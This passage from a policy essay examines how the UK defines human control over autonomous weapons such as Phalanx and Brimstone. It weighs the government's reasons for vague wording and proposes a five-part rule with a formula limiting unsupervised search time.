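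The promised elaboration was mainly procedural. In *JSP936 Part1*, the UK Ministry of Defence expects project teams to develop or modify systems "to achieve and ensure meaningful human control". The document specifies people to consult and risks to record, but sets no minimum that teams could use to judge whether they had succeeded.

Article 36 had published a more specific set of questions in 2019 and had already put them to the government. Minor repeated them to the Lords committee in April 2023. Five ask whether Britain would accept a weapon that applies force on the basis of sensor data if:

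- it identifies people as targets by their biometrics;
- it picks out groups of people by perceived race, gender or age;
- the characteristics it looks for can change after activation without a person certifying the change;
- its users know what it is meant to hit but not which physical features trigger it, as with a neural network;
- its users do not know what else it might mistake for a target.

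The 2024 submission partly answers the last question, by demanding that users understand the expected effect, but does not answer the others. Some should be easy, since a government that calls its approach "human-centric" could presumably say in one sentence that it rejects weapons that select people by race. The fourth question is much more awkward. Answering "unacceptable" would rule out most modern image recognition, but answering "acceptable" would mean admitting that a commander may launch a weapon when nobody can state exactly what triggers it. Project teams will face the same choice, which is a strong reason for the government to answer the question.

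Minor also asked the government whether it agreed with seven statements. Several would commit it to little beyond existing law, such as the statements that users should control the area and duration of a search enough to meet their legal obligations. Others would change what a commander can do. One is that users should set how many times a weapon may apply force in an attack. Another is that the legal judgement should be made close enough to the time of the strike to remain relevant, which directly affects a six-hour search. A third is that a weapon that cannot tell certain civilian objects from military ones should not be used where the two are mixed. The RAF followed a similar rule with Brimstone.

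### The case for keeping the wording flexible

Ministers have a good argument that no single level of involvement suits every weapon. A ship might sink if a person had to approve each shot, while a Brimstone missile might hit a bus if the only requirement were that a person draw its search area. The Lords committee agreed that a minimum is hard to set. The ministry warned in 2022 that limits imposed early in development risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated", because the technology changes fast.

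This is a convincing case against one fixed level of human involvement, but it doesn't show that the rule must be vague. Speed limits in Britain vary from road to road, but every road has one. Some requirements also stay the same as the technology changes. A commander using a weapon controlled by a neural network needs to know what will set it off, just as a commander laying naval mines did in 1907.

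The government's second reason is that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It told the UN that IHL has no gap on autonomy, applies to every military capability and cannot be waived. Much of the behaviour that worries campaigners, such as launching a weapon into a town without knowing what triggers it, is already illegal.

Minor points out that IHL gives no guidance on how long an individual attack may last or how large an area it may cover. British policy relies on limiting both when nobody supervises the weapon. States also disagree about how far the law requires people to make the judgements in an attack, so an officer who is told to obey the law still has incomplete guidance. The government seems to accept this. In its 2024 submission, it wanted the Geneva group to work out how context-appropriate involvement could be applied "practically for different use contexts". Enemark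 had told the Lords committee that the concept was promising but that the work of defining it "has yet to be done".

The third reason concerns adversaries and has two versions. In the first, the government feared that an official definition would help bring about a ban, which it expected hostile states to press for and then ignore. Minto called a new international instrument "a gift to our adversaries". This is a serious objection to some treaties, but a weaker one to a national rule about use, which Britain could change whenever it liked. Such a rule would also avoid the government's complaint that definitions ignore the controls on a weapon, because it would apply to the controls themselves.

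The other version is about secrecy. If an enemy knew that British munitions stop searching after 30 minutes, it could switch its radars off for 31 minutes. If it knew that they never attack within 200 metres of a hospital, it would place its forces inside that distance. These are good reasons to keep the numbers secret, but much weaker reasons to hide which limits exist or who approves them. The US directive's rule on time and area is public, and an enemy cannot learn anything about a particular strike from it. The proportionality rule is also public, even though it gives an unscrupulous enemy a reason to hide behind civilians.

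Secrecy need not prevent outside scrutiny. The Lords committee noted that Parliament has established ways of handling sensitive material. The government replied that it would share "suitable information" about classified programmes with Parliament through appropriate mechanisms.

Vague wording can also help adversaries. Britain wants other states to identify irresponsible uses of autonomous weapons and hold those responsible to account. After a strike like the one on Zaporizhzhia, it would have a stronger case if it could name a limit that its own forces observe and the Russian operators did not. If the standard requires only that human involvement suit the context, Russia can reply that its operators' involvement was suitable.

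### A rule whose demands vary with the weapon

A more definite rule could fix what somebody must establish before an attack and let the answer vary with the weapon and the place. It might have five parts:

1. A named commander must know which civilian objects could trigger the weapon, and must not use it where those objects are mixed with real targets unless a person can check each one.
2. The chance that civilians have moved into danger between the last check and the last possible strike must stay below a set figure.
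3. Anyone whose approval counts as human control must have a source of information other than the system that proposed the target, and time to consult it.
4. If nobody will be able to stop the weapon after launch, the commander must record why no suitable alternative was feasible.
5. Someone outside the programme must approve exceptions and report them to a parliamentary committee, in private where necessary.

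The second part shows how one rule can produce very different limits. If *h* is the chance in each hour that civilians move close to the target and *r* is the highest risk the government will accept, the longest permitted gap in hours is ln(1 − *r*) ÷ ln(1 − *h*). With *r* at 5%, this gives the earlier limits of 29 minutes for a busy town and two and a half hours for a quieter place, but 51 hours for an empty stretch of sea where *h* is 0.1%. The six-hour munition would meet the limit only where *h* was below about 0.85%. The government could publish the rule and keep its value for *r* secret.

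Under these five parts, a captain could leave the Phalanx on automatic in open water, but in a harbour would first have to find out what else flies there that the gun might fire at. A crew could let Brimstone search for tanks on an empty plain, but on a road with buses the crew would have to guide the missile by laser. The reviewer who had 20 seconds would fail the third part, whatever the log recorded, unless a colleague had already checked the target against a separate source.

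One drawback of such a rule is that commanders would often have to guess at *h*, and could guess low under pressure. But even a rough written estimate would give investigators something to compare with what the commander knew, which the word "appropriate" does not. The government argues that autonomy can improve the evidence and timing of decisions and so protect civilians. If that proves true of a particular weapon, a strict limit could push a commander towards an older weapon that does more harm. The fifth part allows exceptions in such cases, but the ministry would have to justify each one with test results.

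Somebody would still have to choose *r*, and 5% is only an illustration. An *r* of 1% would cut the two and a half hours to about 30 minutes, and 20% would extend them to 11 hours. Ministers now leave that choice to whoever decides what is appropriate for each weapon, and need not tell Parliament what was decided.
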